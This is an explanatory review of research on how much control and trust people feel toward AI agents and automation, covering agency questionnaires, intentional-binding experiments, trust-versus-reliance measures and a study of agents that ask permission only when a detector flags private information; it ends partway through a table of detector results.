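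A questionnaire about how much control people generally feel over their lives can help test whether those who feel more in control respond differently to AI agents. It is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single session, because half an hour with an email agent gives someone little reason to change their mind about whether their actions are voluntary. If scores stay the same, the agent may have had no effect, or people may have answered about their lives rather than about the agent.

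Researchers who want to measure a passing state sometimes borrow from such scales anyway. *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026) describes using a 13-item agency questionnaire to measure people's experience during a task with a machine. For *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, the researchers wrote six items inspired by Tapal and colleagues' scale. Rewriting items can make them fit the task, but the evidence for the original scale then no longer applies to them.

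The similarly named Sense of Agency Rating Scale does measure a state. Its ten items are about one specific experience. Researchers developed it for hypnosis, and *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment, Agency* contains a version for general use. One of the scale's two factors is involuntariness, as in "I felt that my experiences and actions were not caused by me". The other is effortlessness, which would be a problem with AI agents because people delegate to them precisely to save effort. Effortless movement under hypnosis may be a sign that a person has stopped steering their own actions, but someone using an agent could find the work effortless and still be fully in charge of it.

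### Inferring agency from perceived time

Questionnaires depend on what people are able and willing to report. Intentional binding is an implicit measure, meaning that researchers infer the sense of agency from something else, in this case a judgement about time. The procedure is as follows:

1. A person presses a key at a moment of their choosing.
2. An effect, such as a tone, follows after a short delay.
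3. The person estimates the delay.
4. The researcher subtracts the real delay from the estimate and averages the result over many trials.

People tend to underestimate the delay between an action and its effect when they caused the effect on purpose. Researchers interpret a shorter estimate as a stronger sense of agency. Suppose the real delay is 500 milliseconds, and a person's estimates average 440 milliseconds when they press the key and 510 when a computer triggers the tone. The average estimate is 70 milliseconds shorter when the person acts.

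The original version of the method uses a clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. People report where the hand was when they pressed the key or heard the tone, both when the press causes the tone and when each happens alone. Comparing the two conditions shows how far the perceived time of the press shifts towards the tone, and how far that of the tone shifts towards the press. A single estimate of the delay can't separate these shifts, but it is quicker and suits more complicated tasks.

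In both versions, nobody mentions control, so participants are less likely to give the answer they think the researcher wants. However, the data are noisy. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) used 432 trials per person over two two-hour sessions, but still had to exclude six of their 40 participants, whose estimates barely tracked the real delays.

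### The flight-simulator experiment

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used binding to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The researchers compared four levels of automation:

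| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the new heading was engaged, showing whether the conflict was resolved. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After nine trials at each level, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

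With each step up in automation, people estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings, both of which indicated a weaker sense of agency. At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button just before the delay began, so the difference between those levels must have come from the earlier steps. This suggests that choosing what to do contributes to the feeling of having done it. If this carries over to AI agents, a user who only approves an agent's plan may feel less like its author than one who made the plan, even though both click the same button.

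Berberian and colleagues also correlated each person's delay estimates with their ratings across the four levels of automation. The average correlation was −0.84, with longer estimates going with lower ratings. They took this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels. The experiment shows that automation affects both measures, but not that they measure the same thing.

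### Agency or only causation?

Researchers disagree about what binding measures. In their review of driving automation, Wen, Kuroki and Asama report that binding matches people's ratings of control in some studies but not in others. They suggest that binding may occur because two events seem closer together in time when one causes the other, whether or not the person feels responsible for either.

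The best evidence that binding reflects a feeling of control is that it disappears when the action is involuntary. The flight simulator results also offer some support. Engaging the new heading led to the outcome in the same way at every level of automation, so a perceived causal link between the two events can't by itself explain why the time estimates differed. However, workload could also explain the difference, because the operators were busiest when automation was lowest, and busier people may keep worse track of time.

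A newer experiment, with a setup more like using an AI agent, supports the other side. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) recruited 50 people to play a game. In one condition, the player pressed the left or right arrow key, the computer said "left" or "right" aloud, and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In the other, the player pressed the spacebar and the computer chose a direction at random.

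Players underestimated the delay between their key press and the computer's voice by 42 milliseconds on average, but there was no binding between the voice and the character's movement. Choosing the direction had no detectable effect on binding, but it clearly affected what players said. They mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly that they hadn't when the computer chose. If binding measured control over the outcome, choosing the direction should have strengthened it.

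Didion and colleagues see no contradiction here, because they distinguish an instinctive feeling of agency from a considered judgement of it, and they think binding measures only the feeling. They conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility for what a computer does on their behalf should prompt them to reflect. Even if they are right about binding, researchers who study AI agents usually want to know whether users believe they can steer or stop the agent. That belief is a judgement, so asking users about it is a more direct measure than binding.

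Binding also suits delays much shorter than the time an agent takes to finish a task. In the game, each delay was under a second. In the flight simulator, automation affected the estimates at 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but not at 0.75, and Berberian and colleagues suggest that the range of delays at which binding occurs depends on the task. There may therefore be no fixed limit of about a second. But someone who waits ten minutes for an agent to sort their inbox will judge the time partly by how bored they were and what else they did, and a researcher could not ask them to repeat the wait 432 times.

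A researcher could instead measure the delay between clicking "approve" and seeing "sent". This would be practical but would measure agency over the click, not over the email the agent wrote. Binding therefore seems more useful for studying quick computer assistance than for studying agents that work alone for minutes.

### Feeling more in control with less influence

Whatever method researchers use, felt control can differ from actual control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square by pressing the left and right keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer secretly helped by ignoring any key press that would turn the dot away from the square once it was heading roughly towards it. After each trial, the students rated how much control they had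 over the dot, from 1 to 9.

The computer discarded 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. At the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster with this help and felt more in control. At the shortest delay, the help didn't affect their speed or their ratings. Only one student noticed that the computer was ignoring many of the key presses.

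The researchers propose that people infer control from success. If the dot went where they wanted, they assume they were steering it. This inference matters more when a delay makes it hard to link each key press to a movement. A statistical model fits this explanation, since the help was related to felt control only through better performance. As in any mediation analysis, though, the link between performance and felt control is only a correlation.

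It is debatable whether the students had less control. Fewer of their key presses counted, but the dot's movement matched their intentions better. An AI agent could create the same ambiguity by ignoring a badly worded instruction and doing what the user meant. The user would have less control over the agent's steps and perhaps more over the result, and it would be unclear which of these a question about "control" refers to.

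These results seem to conflict with those from the flight simulator, where more automation meant less felt control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) looked for the point at which help stops increasing felt control. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while the computer secretly reduced their errors by a set percentage. In the first experiment, with 30 people, felt control was higher with 33% help than with none. With 66% help it wasn't significantly different from no help, and with full automation it was lower, although people's ratings of their own performance kept rising. A second experiment with 30 other people tested levels from 80% to 95%, and felt control began to decline above 90%.

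The two kinds of experiment differ partly in how much the person kept doing. In the joystick task, participants had to keep moving or the cursor disappeared, so they could easily take credit for its accuracy. In the flight simulator, people could see that the computer had taken over whole steps. An agent that writes and sends an email on its own is more like the flight simulator, because the user has nothing to do while it works. The 90% figure therefore shouldn't be used as a guide to how much work an agent can take over.

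People can feel some control over events they don't affect. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key. In 86% of trials, the circle stopped automatically whatever they did, and they knew that such trials were included. They still rated their control over stopping it at 5.82 on a scale from 0 to 10 in these trials, compared with 6.80 when their key press actually stopped it. If the circle flashed when they pressed the key, the rating in automatic trials rose to 6.08. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating, so a flash had to look like a response to the person to raise it.

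The flash had a small effect, but a stop button that lights up when clicked might likewise increase users' feeling of control without giving them any actual control. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) note in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that such illusions can help keep operators engaged but raise ethical questions.

Vantrepotte and colleagues tested whether the reliability of a computer's help also affects the sense of agency. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots and had to press a key to avoid it. In some trials they chose the direction themselves, and in others the computer chose for them. The computer was either less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate. In half of the trials, it also displayed its confidence in each option. Among the 34 people in the analysis, binding varied with the computer's reliability only when the computer displayed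 its confidence. People found the more reliable systems more acceptable with or without this display. Reliability can therefore affect how acceptable people find a system even when it doesn't change their sense of agency, at least as measured by binding.

### What home-made items cost

A validated scale would make studies of AI agents easier to compare, but the published scales measure related ideas. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a scale for predictability, which is one part of control. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) covers how far a system seems to share the user's values, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) covers how cooperative an AI partner seems. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) reports a trial of an AI teacher. The researchers found no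 suitable scale of learner control, so they wrote four items, such as "In this class, I am able to control the way I learn", which formed a single factor. These items might suit studies of other AI teachers, but they don't cover stopping an agent or undoing what it did.

The main cost of home-made items is that studies can seem to disagree when their participants felt exactly the same. Suppose one email agent shows a preview and sends the email as soon as the user approves it. Another sends emails without asking but lets the user recall them for a minute. Users might give these average ratings out of 7:

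| Item | Agent with preview | Agent with recall |
|---|---|---|
| "I knew what the agent would send" | 6 | 3 |
| "I could take back what the agent sent" | 2 | 6 |
| Average of both items | 4 | 4.5 |

A study that used only the first item would find that the preview gives people far more control, one that used only the second would find the opposite, and one that averaged the two would find little difference. Someone who read only the three abstracts might conclude that the evidence on previews is mixed.

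Items that researchers write themselves can also overlap with trust. A person who agrees that "Content changes matched my expectations" might be reporting control over the system or confidence in it. If a control questionnaire includes such items, its scores will correlate with trust scores partly because both measure the same thing. Perceived control could then seem to influence trust more than it does. A third problem is that new items may be unreliable, which makes a small study more likely to miss a real effect.

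Until there is a validated scale, researchers could add the same four questions to their surveys: whether users felt they could direct the agent, predict what it would do, stop it, and undo what it had done. They should report the answers separately, because a design can improve one and worsen another. They also need to record what users could actually do, which even a perfect scale of perceived control can't measure.

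## Does the trust people report match what they do?

The trust people report only loosely matches what they do. In studies of older kinds of automation, people who report more trust rely on the machine only slightly more. The match looks closer when people rate an AI just before deciding whether to take its advice. Noisy measures explain part of the gap, but people also rely on systems they doubt, because checking takes time or they have no better option. Behaviour therefore isn't necessarily a more accurate measure of trust than what people report.

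### How researchers measure reliance

In most experiments on AI advice, people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people relied on AI at the right moments, and 20 used this sequence. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI changed their mind or already agreed.

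Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, calculate three rates from the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's:

- The switch rate is the share of all these disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
- Over-reliance is how often the person switches when the AI is wrong.
- Under-reliance is how often the person doesn't switch when the AI is right.

Suppose Ruth and Karl each disagree with an AI 40 times. The AI is right in 30 of those cases and wrong in 10.

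| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (out of 30) | 21 | 27 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (out of 10) | 7 | 1 |
| Switch rate | 70% | 70% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 10% |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 10% |

Ruth and Karl have the same switch rate, but Ruth switches just as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. She relies on it heavily without telling good advice from bad. If each question has two possible answers, Ruth gets 24 right and Karl gets 36. Ruth would have gotten 30 right by following the AI every time.

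People sometimes follow a machine about as often as it is right, a pattern that Patton (2023) describes as "probability matching" in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. They may look well calibrated, because their reliance matches the machine's accuracy. But unless they can tell which advice is good, they will do worse than the machine would alone.

All three rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, including those where both are wrong. A user who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI could therefore have an over-reliance rate of zero and still be wrong often.

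The rates are also hard to apply to agents. A student who asks an agent to email a professor usually hasn't written a version of their own, so there is no first answer to compare with the agent's. Researchers have to look at other behaviour, and each kind has explanations besides trust:

| Behaviour | What the researcher records | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | How much of the AI's text the person changes | The person ran out of time |
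| Checking | How often the person looks at the AI's work or sources | Checking was easy, or part of the job |
| Approving | The share of proposed actions the person allows | The person clicks "yes" out of habit |
| Sending money | How many points the person gives the AI in a trust game | The person enjoys gambling |

In a trust game, a person starts with some points and chooses how many to send to the AI. The AI receives triple that number and decides how many to return. If someone sends 40 of their 100 points, the AI receives 120. The person finishes with 120 points if the AI returns 60, and with 60 if it returns nothing. When the points are worth money, the person has something to lose, as the definition of trust requires. But the game tests whether people expect the AI to share, which has little to do with whether they expect it to write a good email.

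For systems that raise alarms, Patton separates acting on a warning from relaxing when there is none. False alarms mainly discourage people from acting on warnings, while missed problems mainly discourage them from relaxing when there is no warning. A user might act on every warning from an email agent and still read each message it didn't flag, so a single reliance score would not capture both behaviors.

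### How strong is the link across people?

The best estimate comes from Patton, who collected 25 correlations between stated trust and the use of automation from studies published between 1992 and 2022. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also use automation more than average, compared with 50 if trust and use were unrelated.

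The 25 correlations between reported trust and behavior ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study of only six people. Several others came from the same participants, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 correlations from separate groups would. The studies also predate the widespread use of chatbots.

Trust and reliance can rise together even when the correlation between them across people is weak. In Patton's review, making a machine more reliable tended to increase both. Patton and Wickens (2024) found in *The relationship of trust and dependence* that trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use. A company that improves its agent might therefore see questionnaire scores rise clearly but a smaller change in how much people let the agent do.

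Newer studies of AI advice have mostly found somewhat stronger links:

- *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists relied on an AI's advice, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own reports of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations.
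- *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separates several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI. Only trust in its competence predicted reliance. People who rated its competence one standard deviation higher relied on it about 0.2 standard deviations more, and the evidence for even this was borderline (*p* = 0.04).

The 0.425 is the highest of these figures, perhaps because the question was about reliance itself. People who say they relied on an AI are partly describing what they did, not just giving an opinion of its trustworthiness.

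In the dermatology study, doctors who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at sticking to their own correct judgement when its advice was wrong. So trust seems to have made them accept more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, without helping them tell which was which.

### Trust reported just before a decision

Srinivasan and Thomason studied how trust and reliance vary from one decision to the next. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem. Sixty people answered school science questions, half with an AI that stated its confidence accurately and half with one that was overconfident. Another 20, all doctors, diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

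In all three groups, higher trust was associated with more switching, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. As with the dermatologists, higher trust was associated with accepting more of the advice, whether or not it was right.

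These correlations look far stronger than Patton's, but they measure something different. The researchers pooled all the participants' decisions, calculated the switch rate at each trust rating, and correlated the ratings with those rates. Averaging the decisions this way hides how unpredictable individual ones are.

For example, suppose the switch rate rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with the same number of decisions at each rating. The correlation between trust ratings and average switch rates is then 1. The correlation between trust ratings and individual decisions is only about 0.25, because even people with the highest trust don't switch 30% of the time. A figure like 0.9 therefore shows that average switch rates closely follow trust ratings, but it doesn't show that a rating predicts a person's next decision well.

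Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within each person. Someone who always gives high ratings contributes many of the high-trust decisions, so the pattern could appear even if nobody's behaviour changed when their trust did. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that pooling gives some people more weight than others. They also calculated averages for each person, but these were noisy because some people had few relevant disagreements.

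Further experiments give better evidence that the ratings were informative. When the AI gave reasons for its answer only if a person's trust rating was below 5, people were less likely to reject correct advice at those moments. Giving reasons every time helped less, and in the diagnosis task it made decisions less accurate. Ratings unrelated to how people were about to treat the advice would have been a poor guide to when to offer reasons.

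The researchers then tried a similar method with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons for the other answer when trust was above 8. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with this method and 56.4% without it, and under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with it and 65.1% without it. Each group had only 30 people, who learned after every question whether the AI had been right. Users of an email agent rarely get such quick feedback, so their trust and reliance may be less closely related.

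### When trust falls and behaviour doesn't

People can also lose trust in an AI without changing how they use its work. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to improve two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. A chatbot based on Google's Gemini answered their questions about four papers on Mars exploration. For one draft, the chatbot only cited its sources. For the other, an interface called PaperTrail split each answer into claims, matched them with evidence from the papers and showed which claims lacked support.

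Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail (*p* = 0.015). The researchers measured reliance by comparing the words of each finished text with the original draft, with a score of 1 meaning essentially no changes. Average reliance was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail (*p* = 0.313). Seeing the evidence made people trust the AI less, but there was no sign that they rewrote more of its text.

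This is only weak evidence that their behaviour stayed the same. Reliance scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.29, so a study of 26 people could easily have missed a modest change. Trust and reliance correlated at 0.57 with ordinary citations but at only 0.06 with PaperTrail, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues take as a sign that the new interface may have weakened the link. But with so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary citations and −0.3 to 0.4 for PaperTrail. They overlap, so the two correlations may be closer than they appear.

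Researchers saw a mismatch between the trust people report and what they do as early as 1994, in an experiment with an expert system, an early kind of advice-giving software. Information about the system brought people's confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

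A much larger study found little overall change in either reported trust or trusting behavior. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024. Some versions had a human name, used an informal tone and showed warmth, while others were plainer and more machine-like. Participants then rated their trust in the AI and played a trust game with it for real money.

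People found the most humanlike version more human than the plainest one, but they sent both almost the same amount (*d* = 0.002). Trust ratings didn't rise significantly overall either. They rose in Brazil with the more humanlike designs but fell in Japan with one of them. However, each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

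The two measures agree in that neither showed an overall effect. But comparing averages can't show whether the people who gave the highest ratings also sent the most points. The average amount sent would be the same whether those with the highest ratings sent 80 points and those with the lowest sent 20, or the other way round.

### Why the two come apart

Some questionnaires measure something much more general than the behaviour they are supposed to predict. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) tested a 12-item inventory of people's general disposition to trust others, with statements such as "Most people are honest in their dealings with others". The data came from three earlier experiments in which a robot advised people whether they needed protective gear at a series of buildings.

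In two of the experiments, inventory scores didn't predict how often people followed the robot's advice. In the third, each extra point on the inventory was associated with about 5 percentage points less compliance. A person's first decision predicted later compliance better. In the third experiment, people who followed the robot's first recommendation followed its later advice nearly 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. People who followed its advice right after its first mistake later complied about 19 points more often than those who ignored it.

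The comparison gives behaviour an advantage, because the first decision is the same kind of act as the later ones. Anything that affects them all, such as a dislike of wearing protective gear, helps the first predict the rest. The results show that this inventory predicts compliance with a robot poorly, but not that a person's first decision is a good measure of trust. They also aren't evidence against questionnaires about a particular AI. To test whether more specific questions predict better, researchers could ask the same people about AI in general, a particular email agent and one email it has drafted, and see which answer best predicts whether they check that email before it is sent.

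**Effort and time.** Checking a text takes more effort than doubting it. The NASA researchers had about 20 minutes per task and a slow chatbot, and more than half of them mentioned the lack of time. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Patton also found in an experiment that people's use of automation depended partly on how demanding they found the task.

If effort is part of the explanation, trust should be easier to see in behaviour that takes little effort. Patton's review offers a hint of this. Glancing at a machine takes almost no effort, and people who trusted it more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31). In another study, where people had to take an extra step to see more information, the more trusting people looked more (0.35). But the evidence on glances comes from only 41 people, and the two kinds of study differed in other ways.

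Whether people rely on a system depends partly on their alternatives. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about getting help from AI and from human experts. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI even though they expected mistakes, because it was always available and wouldn't judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

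Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, but eight interviews are too few to establish this. The students also described their own reliance, so the study doesn't test whether reported trust matches behaviour. Still, it shows how someone could use an AI every day without thinking highly of it. A researcher who saw only how often these students used AI would probably overestimate their trust.

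People can also do the task themselves, and in Patton's experiments they used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Researchers who measure only trust would miss this, but they could ask about self-confidence with one more question.

**Hypothetical stakes.** When people have nothing to lose, they don't need much trust to rely on an AI, so low stakes can make them rely on it more than they otherwise would. The NASA researchers were unpaid volunteers, and nobody was going to publish their texts. One said they didn't believe everything the AI told them but thought it was "close enough to complete the task at hand". The same person might have checked much more carefully before putting their name to a real paper.

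The stakes can also affect what people say. Gurney and colleagues point out that the 12-item inventory was tested against what people said they would do, such as buying from an online shop, and not against real purchases. It is easier to say you would let an agent pay your bills than to give it your bank card. None of these studies varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear how much of the gap between reported trust and behavior the stakes explain.

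**Noise.** Noise makes a real correlation look weaker, just as it shrinks the observed difference between two groups. This is called attenuation, and for a correlation it depends on the reliability of both measures:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A researcher might conclude that trust explains 13% of the variation in reliance (0.36²), when the true figure is 36% (0.6²).

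A reliability of 0.4 would be very poor for a questionnaire, but behavioural measures can easily have one that low. Suppose people's true switch rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Observing each person in just one disagreement gives a reliability of 0.16. This rises to about 0.43 with four disagreements and 0.88 with 40. With the same questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.23 with one disagreement and 0.53 with 40. Short experiments can therefore make the link between reported trust and behaviour look weak simply because they record too few decisions.

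Noise is probably only part of the explanation, though. A true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to Patton's average of 0.15 only if the behavioural measures had a reliability of about 0.07, less than half that of the single decision in the example. If their reliability were 0.4, the true correlation would be only 0.25. The formula also corrects only for random error. A person who approves everything out of habit behaves very consistently, so the measure would be reliable without measuring their trust.

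### Why behaviour isn't simply the truer measure

What people do is not necessarily a better guide to their trust than what they say, because both measures have weaknesses. Questionnaire answers can reflect politeness or a misread question, while behaviour also depends on deadlines, habits and the design of the software. One of the NASA researchers left the AI's draft unchanged but questioned the chatbot to check its accuracy. The study's measure counted this as complete reliance on the AI, the same as if the person had never read the draft.

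Approval rates are also an ambiguous measure of trust. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its requests for permission. They could be doing so because they trust the agent, because approving has become a habit, or because they are tired of being asked. Or most of the requests may be sensible, in which case someone who distrusted the agent and read every request could still approve 93% of them.

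Researchers can't tell from an approval rate alone how carefully a user checks an agent's requests. They also need to know which requests were bad. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and its user ought to refuse 50 of them. A careful user refuses those 50, along with 20 harmless ones they aren't sure about. A careless user approves 930 at random without reading any. Both have an approval rate of 93%, but the careful user stops all 50 bad actions and the careless one lets through about 46. Karl and Ruth differed in the same way.

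High approval rates also make it harder to study the link between reported trust and approvals. If nearly everyone approves between 90% and 96% of requests, there is little variation for a questionnaire to predict. The correlation could then be close to zero even among users whose opinions of the agent differ greatly.

Researchers also can't easily infer trust from a record of what happened. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust ratings from information such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimates correlated with the actual ratings at only about 0.5 and were poor at identifying moments of very high or very low trust. More detailed records might give better estimates, but for now researchers still have to ask people what they think of an AI.

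Measuring both reported trust and behavior can rule out some explanations for why people approve an agent's requests. In a test with no real consequences, an agent could occasionally ask to do something its user should refuse, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Researchers could record whether users opened the email before approving it and ask how much they trusted the agent. They could then let users see the agent make a serious mistake. If users had approved requests because they trusted the agent, both their trust ratings and their approvals should fall. If only the ratings fell, users more likely approved requests out of habit, fatigue or a lack of alternatives.

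## Can a single session change how much control people feel?

A single session can leave people feeling more or less in control, depending on which version of an agent they use. In the clearest experiment, people felt more in control of an agent that asked permission only when it detected private information than of one that asked every time. But the agent in that experiment had private information to leak. In a travel-booking experiment, asking permission made no detectable difference. Researchers haven't shown that feeling more in control makes people trust an agent more, or that the feeling outlasts the session.

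### An agent that asks only when privacy is at risk

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang and colleagues had 450 people in the United States use an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. The study took 12 to 15 minutes. Participants first gave real information about themselves, including things they wouldn't want the others in the chat to know, such as a therapist's appointment or credit card debt. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It wrote five messages for each participant, either in a weekly meeting with two colleagues or in a family discussion about a trip. The colleagues and relatives were AI characters that mostly followed a script.

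The experiment compared three autonomy levels:

- The always-ask agent showed each message to the participant, who had to approve or edit it before it went out.
- The risk-contingent agent sent messages by itself unless a second model, GPT-4o, detected sensitive information. It then held the message until the participant approved it.
- The never-ask agent sent everything by itself while the participant watched.

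Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the agent had access to all the information the participant had supplied, only what they were happy to share, or none of it. This made nine groups of 50 people. Before the chat, participants read what their agent could access and what they would be able to control. Afterwards, they rated their control over their personal information from 1 to 5 and answered the 12 items of the Jian scale, which the researchers combined into a single trust score.

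Among people whose agent knew everything, those with the risk-contingent agent reported 0.48 points more perceived control than those with the always-ask agent (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84) and 0.49 points more trust on its 7-point scale (about 0.05 to 0.93). Both differences are roughly 0.4 standard deviations. People with the never-ask agent didn't differ significantly from those with the always-ask agent in trust, privacy concern or willingness to use the agent again.

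The other groups complicate this result. The table shows how far trust in each group differed from trust in the always-ask agent that knew everything, calculated from the published estimates:

| Autonomy level | Agent knew everything | Agent knew only non-sensitive information | Agent knew nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0 | +0.88 | +0.97 |
| Asks when it detects a risk | +0.49 | +0.65 | +0.87 |
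| Never asks | −0.09 | +0.86 | +0.65 |

People trusted the risk-contingent agent more than the always-ask agent only when the agent had private information it could leak. Otherwise they trusted it slightly less, though those differences could easily be due to chance. Withholding private information from the always-ask agent also raised trust more than letting the agent decide when to ask.

Perceived control was also high among people whose always-ask agent had no secrets to leak. In both groups, 86% of people rated their control above the midpoint, the highest share in the experiment. The lowest share was 42%, among people whose never-ask agent had access to everything. So the results don't show that people generally feel more in control when an agent asks less.

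With nothing sensitive to detect, the risk-contingent agent probably never asked. The detector raised only three false alarms in the whole experiment, none of them in these two groups. For these 100 people, the agent behaved like the never-ask agent, except that they had read that it would stop if it found something sensitive. Reading this had no consistent effect on trust, which was a little lower than with the never-ask agent in one group and a little higher in the other.

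Zhang and colleagues suggest that people felt less in control of the agent that let them check everything because constant requests tire people and leave them with all the responsibility. But fatigue seems unlikely here, because participants had only five messages to approve. Judging by how often the agent leaked something and how often the detector flagged it, the risk-contingent agent asked about roughly two of the five, so checking everything added only about three approvals. Approval fatigue is more plausible for someone who uses a coding agent all day.

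Alternatively, people may have judged their control by how well the agent seemed to understand them. An agent that handles small talk alone but stops before mentioning a therapist seems to know what its user cares about. Similarly, in a study by Wen and colleagues, people steering a dot felt more in control when the computer secretly helped them. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask participants to explain their ratings, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

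### Did people have more control or only feel it?

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent's messages had contained sensitive information. The correct answer was yes for everyone whose agent knew everything. Among these participants, 68% of those with the risk-contingent agent answered correctly, compared with 62% with the always-ask agent and 58% with the never-ask agent. The researchers conclude that risk-contingent confirmation helps people spot leaks.

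This is weak evidence, because the difference between 68% and 62% of 50 people is only three people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points. People also need to act on a leak once they notice it, and slightly more people did so with the always-ask agent. Of the 31 people who noticed a leak with that agent, 30 removed at least one piece of sensitive information, compared with 28 of the 34 who noticed one with the risk-contingent agent.

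The risk-contingent agent also gave people less actual control. The detector missed about one leak in six. Participants with the always-ask agent still saw the missed messages before they went out, but the risk-contingent agent sent them without showing them first. This happened with 24 messages and affected 21 of the 50 people in the group whose agent had all the information. On average, that group still felt more in control than the people who could check every message.

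They might have felt less in control if they had noticed all these leaks. Across the three autonomy levels, people whose agent leaked something that the detector missed reported 0.58 points less trust than those whose leaks it caught (*p* = 0.012). They also reported 0.34 points less control, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). When Zhang and colleagues left out everyone affected by a detector error, the risk-contingent agent's advantage in perceived control rose to 0.62 points.

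The main results may make the risk-contingent agent look better than it is, for a related reason. To make sure the experiment worked as intended, the researchers replaced 11 people for whom the detector had missed a leak and never raised a correct alarm, but a real agent would fail some users in the same way.

Newer models would change how often the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues ran several of them on the same 2,250 messages, 377 of which contained a leak:

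| Detector | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, used in the experiment | 316 | 61 | 3 |
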